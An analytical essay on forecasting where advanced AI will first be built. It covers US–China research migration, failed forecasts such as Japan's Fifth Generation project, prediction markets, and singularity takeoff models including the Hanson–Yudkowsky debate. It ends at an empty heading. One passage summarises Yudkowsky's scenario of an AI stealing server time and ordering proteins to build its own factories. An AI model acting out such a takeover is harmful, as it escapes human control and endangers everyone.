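The United States might still have launched the first satellite if its government had chosen a different project. In September 1956 an American army rocket rose more than 1,000 kilometres, and with a working final stage it could perhaps have put a satellite into orbit. But the government had given the job to another project, Vanguard, partly because it looked less military. Vanguard's first attempt failed in December 1957, when the rocket blew up on the launch pad. Eight weeks later the army team launched the first American satellite. The team's leader, Wernher von Braun, had built missiles for Nazi Germany before moving to the United States, so migration affected this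 race as well.

National income would have been a poor guide to who launched the first satellite, but a better guide to what followed. After Sputnik the United States also concentrated its effort. Its space agency received more than 4% of the federal budget at its peak in the mid-1960s, and American astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969, which no Soviet cosmonaut ever did. The race model predicts this pattern, since the weaker contender has a much better chance of winning a single step than a long series of them.

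An AI project could follow either pattern. A government that put most of its country's chips and best researchers into one laboratory might beat a richer country that had spread its own among several companies. But the richer country could do the same once it noticed, unless the first country's move had already decided the outcome.

### Do people and money follow the leader?

Defenders of the argument from size can reply that mobility makes the future easier to predict. If researchers and investors go wherever the best laboratories are, the leader attracts more of both, much as the larger city does in the urn model. A forecaster then only needs to identify the current leader.

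In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) looked up 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who were working at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and only ten had gone to Chinese ones, despite the pandemic, visa delays and a series of prosecutions that alarmed many Chinese scientists. The United States also attracts investment. Investors funded 1,953 new AI companies there in 2025, more than ten times as many as in any other country, according to Fortune.

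But the ten who left had an unusually large effect. One was Yang, whose company later made Kimi K3. Two of the ten founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology companies, and five became professors at leading universities. A forecaster can't use an average stay rate to predict whether the few who leave will include someone like Yang.

The leading country also becomes less attractive to researchers as a rival catches up. In KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, Sheehan said that five or ten years ago people had to go to the United States to do the best AI research, but that China now offers plenty of opportunities to work at the forefront. In Carnegie's figures, the two countries together employed 73% of the researchers in 2022 and 75% in 2025, but the United States went from leading China by 19 percentage points to trailing it by seven. Mobility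 therefore seems to make "the United States or China" a safer forecast without making it any easier to choose between them.

Very few foreign researchers have gone to China to work on AI. In Carnegie's sample, only about 3% of the researchers working there took their first degree abroad. De Garis's forecast for China included a condition about foreign researchers. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that over the past two years China has tried to attract more of them with a visa for scientists and generous grants, while the American government has made it harder for companies to hire foreigners.

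Leading countries can also drive people away. Germany dominated chemical research in the early twentieth century and was one of the best places to study physics until 1933, when the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish scientists. A forecaster who assumed Germany would keep attracting talent because it led would have been wrong within a few years. American visa rules are far less severe. But many of the people in Carnegie's sample chose where to study or work before the latest restrictions and research cuts, as EdexLive notes, so the full effect may not be visible yet.

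### Forecasts that change the race

Governments and investors also read forecasts, and their responses can make a forecast wrong. In August 1939 Albert Einstein, with Szilard's help, wrote to President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible. He added that Germany had stopped selling uranium and that German physicists were studying it.

The leaders of the Manhattan Project believed for most of the war that they were racing Germany, according to *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission*, from the US government's Office of Scientific and Technical Information. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Robert Furman, the project's head of foreign intelligence, later said that the project "was built on fear" of what the enemy had. Germany never came close to a usable bomb, but without that fear the United States would probably have spent less and finished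 its own bomb later, perhaps after the war had ended.

The race model can illustrate such a response. Suppose the leader has a success rate of 3% a year and its only rival 2%, so the leader has a 60% chance of being first. A forecaster publishes this, and the rival responds by raising its effort by 60%, which lifts its success rate to 3.2%. The leader's chance falls to 3/6.2, or 48%, so publishing the forecast has made it wrong.

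The forecaster could instead look for a number that stays true after people have read it. Call it p, and suppose the rival always raises its effort by the fraction p. The forecast comes true if

p = 3 / (3 + 2(1 + p))

which gives 2p² + 5p − 3 = 0, and so p = 0.5. The rival, told that the leader has a 50% chance, raises its rate by half to 3%, and the two are then equal.

Investors could have the opposite effect by backing the favourite. The table uses the same rule for them, so a forecast of p raises the leader's effort by the fraction p.

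| Who responds to the forecast | Forecast that comes true |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 60% |
| The rival | 50% |
| The leader's investors | 72% |
| Both | 60% |

Real responses won't follow such a neat rule, and a forecaster would have to guess their size. Their direction is uncertain too, because a warning that China is about to win could lead the American government to spend more or persuade good researchers to move to Beijing.

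When both sides respond, the 60% forecast is right again, but both are working 60% harder. Their combined success rate rises from 5% to 8% a year, so the average wait for the breakthrough falls from 20 years to 12.5. Publishing the forecast therefore makes the breakthrough come sooner without changing either side's odds of getting there first.

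## Forecasts of the place and how they have fared

For more than forty years, people have published forecasts of where advanced AI will come from. We don't yet know which forecasts are right about who will be first, but several made claims about the 1990s, 2010s or early 2020s that we can now check. The first forecast to attract wide attention named Japan, for reasons that had little to do with size.

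### Japan's Fifth Generation

In October 1981 the Japanese government announced a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers. The first four generations had differed mainly in their components, from vacuum tubes to dense chips. The fifth was meant to hold conversations, understand speech and pictures, learn, and make decisions. The government planned to spend about $450 million and expected companies to match or double that. In 1982 it opened a research institute in Tokyo, ICOT, with about 40 researchers on loan, mostly from the big computer companies. The director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, insisted that everyone except himself be under 35.

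Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, and the writer Pamela McCorduck published a book about the project in 1983. In *The fifth generation*, a magazine excerpt from the book, Feigenbaum and McCorduck (1984) wrote that the new technology would give Japan an "unequivocal advantage" over the rest of the world, perhaps by the mid-1990s. They thought Japan had a strong reason to make its living from knowledge, because it had only half as many people as the United States, less land than Montana, and almost no natural resources. It also had good schools and, unlike the United States, a national plan for AI.

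According to The Christian Science Monitor's *The great race*, a review from August 1983, they gave the United States a lead of two to three years but warned that it was losing this lead "at the rate of one day per day". They wanted a national laboratory to preserve the lead. *Computer Chronicles Revisited 24*, a blog post about a television programme from the same period, reports that Feigenbaum also told viewers that the United States was clearly ahead but had to move fast to stay there. So they forecast that Japan would win if the United States did nothing.

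In response, the US Defense Department spent about $1 billion on advanced computing and AI over the next ten years, and Britain and other European countries started programmes too. *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race* (Garvey, 2020) describes this as a global race that ran for more than a decade, and compares it with the present one between the United States and China. The American programme didn't produce thinking machines either, and Japan's project had problems that American spending hadn't caused. Both facts weaken a possible defence of Feigenbaum and McCorduck, which is that their warning worked.

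#### What the project delivered

The engineers came fairly close to their hardware target, a machine with about a thousand processors that could make between 100 million and a billion logical inferences per second. An inference is one step of reasoning from a rule, such as concluding that a bird has wings because all birds do. They built five models, the largest with 512 processors, according to the Information Processing Society of Japan (IPSJ) Computer Museum. Figures in Kahaner's *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (1993) imply about 200,000 inferences per second for each processor. If all 512 worked at full speed, the largest model would have made about 100 million inferences per second, the bottom of the target range.

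The Fifth Generation Computer Project took eleven years instead of ten. It cost ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) and employed around 100 young engineers, according to Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993). Feigenbaum and McCorduck had expected several hundred scientists.

The machines did much less for AI. When the Japanese showed one in the United States in October 1989, experts were impressed by the computer but had expected a bigger advance in AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Fifth-Generation Computer' Makes U.S. Debut* (1989). In June 1992 a New York Times story, which San José State University reproduces, described the project as "fizzling to a close". The Japanese government offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners.

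John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", had expected roughly this. In his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), he wrote that building the parallel machines was straightforward engineering and would very probably succeed, but that common-sense reasoning needed discoveries that nobody could schedule. When he visited ICOT and asked who was working on it, he was told that no one was. He also doubted that engineers on loan for three years were the right people to try.

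Feigenbaum and McCorduck had compared the AI of their time to the cars of 1890. They thought Japan would do what Henry Ford did and turn a hand-built curiosity into a mass-market product. That was a reasonable expectation of Japan in 1983, but the product did not exist yet. The project had also committed to logic programming, in which people write down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows, whereas today's leading systems learn from data. Ordinary commercial computers also soon outperformed the project's special machines.

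A forecast based on size would have done better here. IBM alone spent about $1.5 billion on research in 1982, more than three times what the Japanese government spent on the whole project. The project was still useful. Odagiri and colleagues (1997), in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, concluded that its most important effect was to spread knowledge, and that borrowing researchers was a good way around a labour market in which people rarely changed employers. They doubted that the project was a model for later ones.

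### De Garis and a growth gap

Hugo de Garis worked in Japan for eight years and moved to a Chinese university in 2006. In the September interview *Hugo de Garis*, Nason (2007) asked him whether China would be the first to develop human-level AI. He said that depended on whether China could attract and, more critically, keep the world's best AI researchers.

His argument from size appears later in the interview, where he says that American dominance must end. China had 1.3 billion people and an economy growing by 10% a year, while America had 0.3 billion people and 3% growth. If both rates continued, the size of China's economy relative to America's would be multiplied by 1.10/1.03, or about 1.068, every year. The time it takes to double is

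ln 2 / ln(1.10/1.03) ≈ 10.5 years

In 2007 China's economy was about a quarter the size of America's at market exchange rates, so two doublings of that ratio would have made them equal around 2028. The projection would have put China at about four-fifths of the American level by 2025, but the actual figure was nearer two-thirds because Chinese growth slowed. (Adjusted for China's lower prices, its economy overtook America's in the 2010s.) The projection did decently over eighteen years, but the slowdown matters a great deal for the next eighteen. If China grows by 5% a year and the United States by 2%, the ratio takes about 24 years to double.

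De Garis's other predictions were less accurate. He thought foreigners wouldn't come in large numbers until China had high salaries, free speech and democratic institutions. He expected China to become a democracy within 10 to 15 years, or between 2017 and 2022. He based this on a worldwide trend. More than 120 of about 200 countries were democracies, and he calculated that at the rate the others were changing, no dictatorships would be left by about 2040. China instead moved away from democracy, and in 2018 it abolished the two-term limit on its presidency.

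He also expected a "brain drain to China" from America and Europe to speed up from about 2017, and many cities in eastern China to match American purchasing power by about 2020. Neither happened. Even Shenzhen, one of the richest, was still well below the American average in 2020. The senior AI researchers who have recently moved to China are mostly Chinese people returning home.

He had reason to be cautious about foreigners. In the 1990s he was one of many Western researchers who moved to Japan, and by 2007 very few of them were still there. He said Japan had failed the "foreigner friendly" test.

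China has not met de Garis's condition so far either, yet it has become America's closest challenger. He seems to have underestimated how many good researchers China would train for itself. However, his condition was for coming first, which China has not done. If it does come first with few foreigners and no democracy, he will have predicted the right country but been wrong about why it would succeed.

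### Goertzel's list

Ben Goertzel spent four weeks in China in the summer of 2009, partly to see whether de Garis was right about its potential. Goertzel (2009), in *Will China Build AGI First?*, judged that he probably was, provided that a moderate number of AGI researchers took up the opportunities there. He gave these reasons for and against:

| In China's favour | Against China |
|---|---|
| An economy still growing during a world recession | University courses confined to narrow disciplines |
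| Students and researchers willing to work long hours | Little experience of managing complex software projects |
| Strong teaching of mathematics and algorithms | Workplaces where juniors hesitate to criticise or share ideas |
| No loss of faith in AI like the one in America | Isolation, because of limits on travel and websites |
| A central government that can move money quickly | |
| Cheap, highly educated labour | |

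Much like de Garis, Goertzel thought China might overtake everyone else if it could attract enough foreign AGI experts. He thought good ideas could come from any country, including China, so whoever could build an international research community would probably win. Foreigners would also bring the management skills that China was short of. But Chinese universities paid little by international standards, and many researchers had families who did not want to move.

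Several items on the list have proved accurate. The Chinese government invested heavily in AI, and Chinese universities produced the mathematicians and programmers who now staff the country's laboratories. China's lack of software experience stopped mattering as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance grew. The list omits advanced chips, which are now probably China's most serious shortage. In 2009 China could buy whatever chips it could afford, and few people thought AGI would need so many.

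Goertzel also predicted that if China did not take the lead, it would be because it had failed to recruit and keep foreigners. China doesn't lead and few foreigners went there, which fits the prediction, but America's advantage in chips and money would explain the result at least as well. With several possible causes present at once, the prediction is very hard to check.

Neither man was a neutral observer. De Garis worked for a Chinese university, and Goertzel was talking to several about research funding and considering spending part of each year in China. Both were foreign AGI researchers themselves, and both concluded that such researchers were what China needed most.

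### The plan of 2017 and the case from data

In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan for China to keep pace with the leading countries in AI by 2020, lead the world in some AI technologies and applications by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Governments set targets like these partly to motivate people, so missing one is not the same as making a bad forecast.

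The first two dates have passed. In 2020 China was strong in computer vision, but it had nothing to match GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released that year. By 2025 its companies were making many of the best open-weight models, which probably meets the second target, since that target covers only "some" technologies. China could also meet the third target and become the main centre of the field without being the first to build advanced AI.

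Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google's business in China and later an investor in Beijing, made the best-known case for China in his book *AI Superpowers* (2018). He thought deep learning was a once-in-decades breakthrough and that most of the remaining work was applying it. Among those with enough computing power and engineering skill, he argued, whoever had the most data would do this best. He believed China had more data because people there did so much of their shopping, paying and travelling through their phones, and that it also had entrepreneurs who had survived ferocious competition at home.

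Lee was mainly forecasting who would profit from AI, and he accepted that America had more of the very best researchers. His argument about data has not held up well for frontier models. Language models learn mostly from text, and records of what people buy are little help. The internet has far more English text than Chinese, but Chinese companies can train on English too, so neither country gained much of an advantage. Computing power has also continued to matter, rather than becoming unimportant beyond some threshold. His argument about entrepreneurs has held up better, since DeepSeek and Moonshot were both only about two years old when they became known around the world.

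### Barnard's case against China

Nathan Barnard (2024) argued the opposite in a blog post, *China-AI forecasts*. He thought it very unlikely that China could seriously challenge American and allied companies in the race for transformative AI without major political reform, which he didn't expect while Xi Jinping was alive. Unlike de Garis, he thought China could compete without democracy, but would probably need the rule of law.

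He argues that China will probably be able to compete for leadership in AI if it becomes a rich country, but that it probably won't become one. By his count, only South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Hong Kong have gone from low to high income without relying on oil in the past 70 years. Of the 53 rich countries and territories that are neither oil states nor tiny, all but two are democracies, and all 53 have laws that bind people fairly reliably.

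Barnard explains this pattern by how poor countries grow. At first they can grow by moving people to cities and building steelworks and power stations with existing technology. After that, growth has to come from new companies with new products, and powerful people often block those companies to protect their own profits. Chinese state firms, for example, keep workers on to avoid unrest, and the government has punished business leaders for becoming too successful. China also has an ageing population and higher wages than competitors such as Vietnam.

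The figure of two in 53 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is the share of rich countries that are not democracies. The relevant figure is the share of fast-growing non-democracies that become rich, and calculating it would require also counting those that failed to. Barnard himself warns that cause and effect are very hard to establish here.

The bigger problem is that a country may not need to be rich on average to compete in AI. One of Barnard's readers pointed out that China's eight coastal provinces and municipalities have 480 million people, more than the United States, and produce half of China's output. Their output per person is about $18,000, roughly the level of the poorer rich countries. Another reader thought national growth would hardly matter if AGI arrived within a few years.

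Whether Barnard's forecast has held so far depends on what counts as a serious challenge. Chinese laboratories have stayed within several months of the frontier without any of the reforms he thought China would probably need. If a serious challenge means taking the lead, he has been right for two years. But export controls, which had had little time to work when he wrote the post, may be holding China back more than its politics are.

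### What forecasters expect now

Recent forecasts come with numbers, but they measure different things.

| What people estimated | United States | China | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being the first country with AI-driven growth above 30% (December 2025) | 39% | 22% | about 25 |
| Chance that the first AGI comes from a company with its headquarters there (August 2025) | at least 74% | not listed | 61 |
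| Average expected share of "digital minds" produced there (early 2025) | 43% | 31% | 57 |

The first row comes from Manifold's *Where will the "AI revolution" first take place?*, a play-money prediction market. The winner will be the first country, or group of countries such as the European Union, whose economy grows at an annual rate above 30% for at least one quarter, with a clear link to AI developed or used there. That is about 6.8% growth in three months. The market's creator decides whether the link is clear enough.

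This rule helps small countries, because a few large companies can greatly change a small country's economic figures. Ireland's economy grew by about a quarter in 2015, mostly because multinational companies moved assets there. That may be why traders gave Singapore 6%, more than Britain or the European Union. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that growth from AI also depends on labour markets, government finances and public readiness. The 39% is therefore not an estimate of the chance that the United States develops advanced AI first.

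The second row is closer to that question. In Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025), forecasters gave Alphabet, Google's parent company, a 34.6% chance, OpenAI 21.2% and Anthropic 18.2%. All three have their headquarters in California, so together they put the American total at 74% or more, depending on the chances of other American companies. But Alphabet's share includes DeepMind, which is based in London, and The Information reports that two Manifold markets also had Google DeepMind as the favourite. If all of Alphabet's share were assigned to London, the American minimum would fall to 39%.

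The third row comes from *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), which surveyed experts about computer systems capable of subjective experience. It asked them to assume that the first such system would appear by 2040 and to predict where people would be producing them ten years later. Of the 57 who answered, 34 expected a larger share from the United States than from China, 15 expected the reverse, and eight expected equal shares. Some thought China might have fewer ethical objections, or more demand because of its population.

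These are shares of later production, so someone who was certain that the United States would be first could still have answered 43%. The sample may also lean towards America. Of the 67 people in the whole survey, 27 said they lived in the United States, 15 in Britain and eight elsewhere, and 17 did not say.

Forecasters are more confident about the type of developer than about the country. In October 2026 Metaculus showed an 87% chance that the group behind the first AGI would be part of a for-profit company (129 forecasters) and an 11% chance that it would be part of a government project (97 forecasters). The experts surveyed by Caviola and Saad also expected companies to produce far more digital minds than governments, with median shares of 65% and 15%. Feigenbaum and McCorduck, by contrast, had seen the government-led project as Japan's great advantage. Knowing that a company will probably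 be first helps little in predicting the country, because China's leading developers are companies too.

Metaculus forecasters also expected someone to launch an AGI project on the scale of the Manhattan or Apollo programmes around February 2028, and the first general AI system to follow in November 2030. If both dates are right, such a project would have almost three years to build the first system, so 11% seems rather low. The forecasters may expect governments to pay companies to do the work, or to start too late to catch up with them. The answers may also be inconsistent, because different people answered each question.

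### Would "the leader stays ahead" have done better?

Few of these forecasts can be scored properly. Feigenbaum and McCorduck gave a rough date, and Japan did not have the advantage they predicted by then, but their forecast was conditional on America doing nothing, and America did act. De Garis gave dates for his conditions but not for the arrival of AI. Goertzel gave no date, and none of them gave a probability for the country they named.

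All of them could have simply predicted that the leading country would keep its lead. In 1983, 2007, 2009, 2018 and 2024 the leader was the United States, which still has the best models. That prediction has been more accurate than the forecast for Japan and, so far, more accurate than every forecast that China would take the lead.

The rule has arguably predicted the right country in every decade since AI research began in the 1950s, even though some of the decisive work happened elsewhere, such as AlexNet in Toronto. It has been poor at predicting organisations. Someone applying it in 2010 would have chosen an established university or company, and could not have chosen OpenAI or Anthropic, which did not exist yet.

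It has also failed for countries in other technologies. It would not have predicted that the Soviet Union would launch the first satellite in the 1950s. Japan overtook the United States in memory chips in the 1980s, and South Korea overtook Japan in the 1990s. Taiwan took the lead in making the most advanced processors in the late 2010s. Feigenbaum and McCorduck were writing while Japan was overtaking the United States in one industry after another, so it was reasonable to wonder whether AI would be next.

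The rule's reliability depends on which of these histories AI resembles. Under a standard formula, Laplace's rule of succession, something that has happened in s out of n periods has a chance of (s + 1)/(n + 2) of happening in the next one. The leading country in AI changed in none of the seven decades from the 1950s to the 2010s, which gives a 1/9, or 11%, chance of a change in the following decade. In memory chips it changed in two of the four decades from the 1980s to the 2010s, which gives 3/6, or 50%.

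Suppose that advanced AI arrives in about four years, close to the Metaculus date for general AI, and that whoever leads then builds it. The chance that the United States still leads, and so builds it, is (8/9)^0.4, or about 95%, based on the history of AI, and (1/2)^0.4, or about 76%, based on memory chips. Both estimates assume that the lead is equally likely to change in every decade, so they would be too high if a new method upset the field or rivals could catch up faster than they used to.

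The rule is much worse at predicting the main challenger. Japan seemed to be that challenger in 1983, but it has no company near the frontier today. China looked like an outsider in 2007, when its AI companies were small and most of the best research was in America and Europe. De Garis and Goertzel were wrong about how China would get close, but they picked it years before it had a model worth comparing with an American one.

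## Fast or slow, local or global: what singularity arguments assume

The race model and most forecasts of where advanced AI will first be developed end when someone builds it. If other countries could build it a few months later, being first might bring little more than prestige. People who expect a technological singularity think being first could bring much more, because advanced AI could help build AI better than itself. How much the place matters then depends on how fast AI improves, and on whether the improvement happens inside one project or across the world economy.

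### Good and Vinge

The British mathematician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He argued that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

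Good estimated that simulating every neuron in a brain might cost $100 billion, at $10 per neuron. He doubted that anyone would provide more than about £100 million for the machine, and thought even that might be hard to raise before it existed. The paper's only clue about where it would be built is that the builder would need a lot of money.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the word "singularity" in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He meant the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which progress would run out of control and today's ideas about the future would stop being useful. He thought the great changes might come a month or two afterwards, or even a day or two. He said he would be surprised if such intelligence were created before 2005 or after 2030. The Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system, November 2030,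 falls just inside that range.

Vinge described four routes to this event. A computer might become superhumanly intelligent, a large network and its users might "wake up" together, people might merge closely with their computers, or biologists might improve the human brain. He thought the internet, as a combination of people and machines, might get there first. If it did, the event would have no single location.

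### Four kinds of takeoff

When Sandberg surveyed the subject, writers were using "singularity" in at least nine ways. The most common meanings were accelerating technological change, a point beyond which nobody can predict the future, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. A few writers used the word for the moment growth starts to slow.

Sandberg adds that any of these might be local or global, and fast or slow. A local takeoff happens to one entity or small group, and a global one to the whole economy. The two distinctions give four combinations:

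| | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | One AI project overtakes the rest of the world within weeks | World output starts to double every month or so, with countless firms contributing |
| Slow | One company improves its AI in secret for ten years, then outcompetes everyone | Growth rises over decades as AI spreads from industry to industry |

**Fast and local.** *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), gives the standard example. An AI rewrites its own software and buys or steals time on other people's servers. It then works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, and uses the proteins to build molecular factories and much faster processors. By the end, a rival that started seven days behind has no chance of catching up. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020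 and nothing like this followed, but it was a specialised program that could not plan the other steps.

The economist Robin Hanson describes a fast and global singularity in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. The human population doubled about every 250,000 years when people were hunters and every 900 years once they farmed, and since the Industrial Revolution the world economy has come to double about every 15 years. Growth became roughly 250 times faster with farming and 60 times faster with industry. Hanson says that another jump of this size would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month, though dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months.

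He thinks the most likely cause is software copies of human brains, which firms everywhere could use as cheap skilled workers. If the change came as gradually as the Industrial Revolution did, relative to the growth rates of the time, the world economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first unusual growth. Over the next two years it might grow a million-fold, doubling about every five weeks. A five-year takeoff is slow by some definitions, but nearly all of the growth would come in the last two years.

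**Slow and local.** Human evolution, as Yudkowsky describes it, is a precedent. Our ancestors' lead over chimpanzees grew over millions of years because useful new genes in one group could not spread to the other. For AI, this combination is probably the least likely of the four, since a company would have to keep its secrets and its staff for many years.

The Industrial Revolution is the obvious example of a slow, global transition. Growth took a few centuries to reach its modern rate, and many firms and countries took part.

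### Christiano's measure of speed

Writers define a slow takeoff differently. AI Impacts, a research group, notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts a takeoff lasting minutes to days as fast, months or years as moderate, and decades or centuries as slow. Many people instead use a measure based on economic output from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

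Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, several times the usual rate. Here are two invented paths to the first year in which output doubles:

| Year | Growth on path A | Growth on path B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 3% |
| 2 | 15% | 4% |
| 3 | 25% | 8% |
| 4 | 45% | 25% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

On path A, output grows by 125% over the first four years, so the takeoff is slow. On path B, it grows by only 45%, so the takeoff is fast. People on path A would have several years of obvious boom as a warning.

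Christiano expects something like path A because building a slightly worse version of a technology is easier than building the real thing. He therefore thinks somebody will build nearly-general AI first, and that it will have changed the economy a great deal before fully general AI arrives. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Yudkowsky objects that growth could stay ordinary until very near the end.

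*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that steady progress in AI can also count as a fast takeoff under Christiano's test. Suppose the part of the economy that AI drives grows tenfold every year, while the rest grows by 3%. Once the AI part reaches about 11% of output, the whole economy doubles within the next year. But it grew by only about 26% in the previous four years, so the takeoff counts as fast, even though the AI part grew at a constant rate. If the AI part tripled every year instead, it would be about half of the economy before the first one-year doubling. Output would already have more than doubled in the previous four years, so the takeoff would count as slow.

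A gradual takeoff may still be fast. The researcher Tom Davidson expects about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. He expects significantly superhuman AI within another year. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the slope of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

Christiano's essay also ties speed to place by contrasting a breakthrough within a small group, which he calls "fast", with a continuous acceleration across the wider economy. But his numerical test does not depend on place, since one company could produce all of the extra growth on path A, and thousands could share in the growth on path B.

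### From an intelligence explosion to a single winner

Good argues that an ultraintelligent machine would be better than people at designing machines, and that the machines it designed would be better still. His conclusion compares machines with people, so it would still follow if a thousand laboratories in fifty countries all built such machines in the same week. It doesn't establish whether one project would get far ahead of the others.

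To conclude that one project would pull ahead of the whole world, we have to add three premises:

1. The project can keep improving its AI with little help from outside.
2. Others cannot copy the improvements in time.
3. The gains do not run out before the project is far ahead.

If the project needs outside help, its suppliers limit its speed and can sell the same help to its rivals. If others can copy its work, they stay close behind. If the gains run out early, the leader stops improving and everyone else catches up.

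The three premises are not independent, so multiplying their probabilities does not give the chance of a local takeoff. If each premise had a 70% chance, for example, multiplying would give 34%. Yudkowsky imagines a trick that leads to superintelligence five seconds after its discovery. A rival is unlikely to find the same trick in those five seconds and would have no time to copy it. Large enough gains therefore make the second premise almost certain, and they make the first more likely because a project that finishes quickly needs fewer supplies.

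### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about these premises in a long series of blog posts. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collect the posts along with later material. ("Foom" is slang for a very sudden rise in an AI's abilities.)

#### Can a project do it alone?

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that makes tools for improving other tools. It plans to keep the best ones for itself and use them to make better ones, until its costs are so low that it can take over most of the world's industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. By his count, at most three bursts of mutual improvement in history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

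The nearest real case he knew was the California laboratory of computer engineer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 he showed the results to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. The demonstration included the first mouse the public had seen, video conferencing, email and hypertext, the system of links the web now uses. His team had understood the most powerful invention of the century years before almost anyone else.

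Engelbart's team did not take over anything. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubts that a few more brilliant ideas would have helped, even if Engelbart could have travelled forward in time to see modern software. Most tools need thousands of small improvements before they work well, more than any one laboratory can supply, and these usually come from a large community of people who make and use them.

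Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools were not recursive enough, because they helped people work without improving their brains. Farming, science and computers all made later inventions easier, but none of them let anyone enlarge a human brain or speed up its neurons. An AI could use its gains to improve the intelligence that produced them, so Yudkowsky thinks its growth could break the pattern of every earlier technology. Hanson was not persuaded that AIs would build on past successes any better than human teams with good tools do.

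The difference might matter because any work left to people limits the speedup. If a tool helps with a fifth of an engineer's work, it can make the engineer at most 25% faster, even if the tool is infinitely fast. If AI does 90% of the work instantly, the limit is ten times the old speed. The limit disappears only when AI does everything. Engelbart's tools were a long way from that, so his failure is good evidence about partial automation but much weaker evidence about a laboratory that no longer needs people. It is also a single case, and Crafts's warning about single cases applies to failures too.

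#### Can others copy the improvements?

Hanson listed 15 things that affect how far the winner of a competition gets ahead of the rest. A few crucial design choices, early wins that make later wins easier, and laws against sharing widen the gap. Leaks, common standards and competitors' need to buy from each other narrow it. He thinks leaks have become more important over time. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, whereas the pioneers of farming and industry gained a much smaller lead over their neighbours.

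Yudkowsky accepted the list and added some items, including how differently the competitors are designed. He later raised a good challenge to his own side by asking why, if knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge, the leading country isn't moving further ahead of the second. He answered that knowledge crosses borders. When he wrote, China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at 3%, because China could cheaply import what others had already worked out.

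His local scenario therefore depends on AI projects being more like separate species than neighbouring countries. He imagines a few secretive projects whose AIs differ so much that one can't use another's improvements.

The evidence since 2013 is against Yudkowsky on design. Nearly all the leading language models are transformers, developers can train one model on another's outputs, and Chinese laboratories usually follow American ones within months. Yudkowsky had already moved towards Hanson's view on this, because open-source chess programs had improved faster by sharing their methods. But he was right to take secrecy seriously, since companies now withhold the training code for most notable models.

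Partial secrecy may not protect a lead. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* ("DSA" stands for decisive strategic advantage, enough superiority to dominate the world) compares two projects to cars pushed by the same strong wind, which represents public research. If the leader finds only 10% of its new ideas itself and takes the rest from public research, both projects owe most of their progress to that research. As public research speeds up, the leader's advantage in ideas grows slightly, but its lead in time shrinks dramatically.

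#### Do the gains run out?

Yudkowsky explains this premise using Fermi's Chicago reactor. Each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The reaction dies away if k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is below 1, and grows if k is above 1.

For AI, let k be the amount of further improvement that each unit of improvement makes possible. Starting from one unit, the total is

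1 + k + k² + k³ + …

which comes to 1/(1 − k) if k is less than 1. A k of 0.5 gives two units in total and a k of 0.9 gives ten, after which progress stops unless people add more. If k stays above 1, the total has no limit.

Whether the takeoff is fast also depends on how long each round takes. With a k of 1.1, the size of each round's improvement doubles about every seven rounds. That is seven weeks if each round is a week of rewriting software, but seven years if each round needs a year of building. The speed of Fermi's reactor also depended on the length of each round. Its k was 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons came out late. If the prompt neutrons, which come out almost immediately, had given the same k on their own, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

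The main reason to expect a low k is that people make the easy discoveries first. In many computing problems, each equal step forward takes several times as much computing power as the one before. Yudkowsky replies that natural selection did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had needed for the previous step, so intelligence did not become drastically harder to improve around the human level.

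Hanson interprets the same history differently. He thinks human brains differ only modestly from those of other primates, and that people got ahead mainly by sharing what they learned. If so, evolution is evidence for the power of large communities, and a single brilliant AI would lack the main advantage people had. This seems to be the deepest disagreement between the two. Fossils are unlikely to settle it, and measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research would be better evidence.

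#### Hanson's later version

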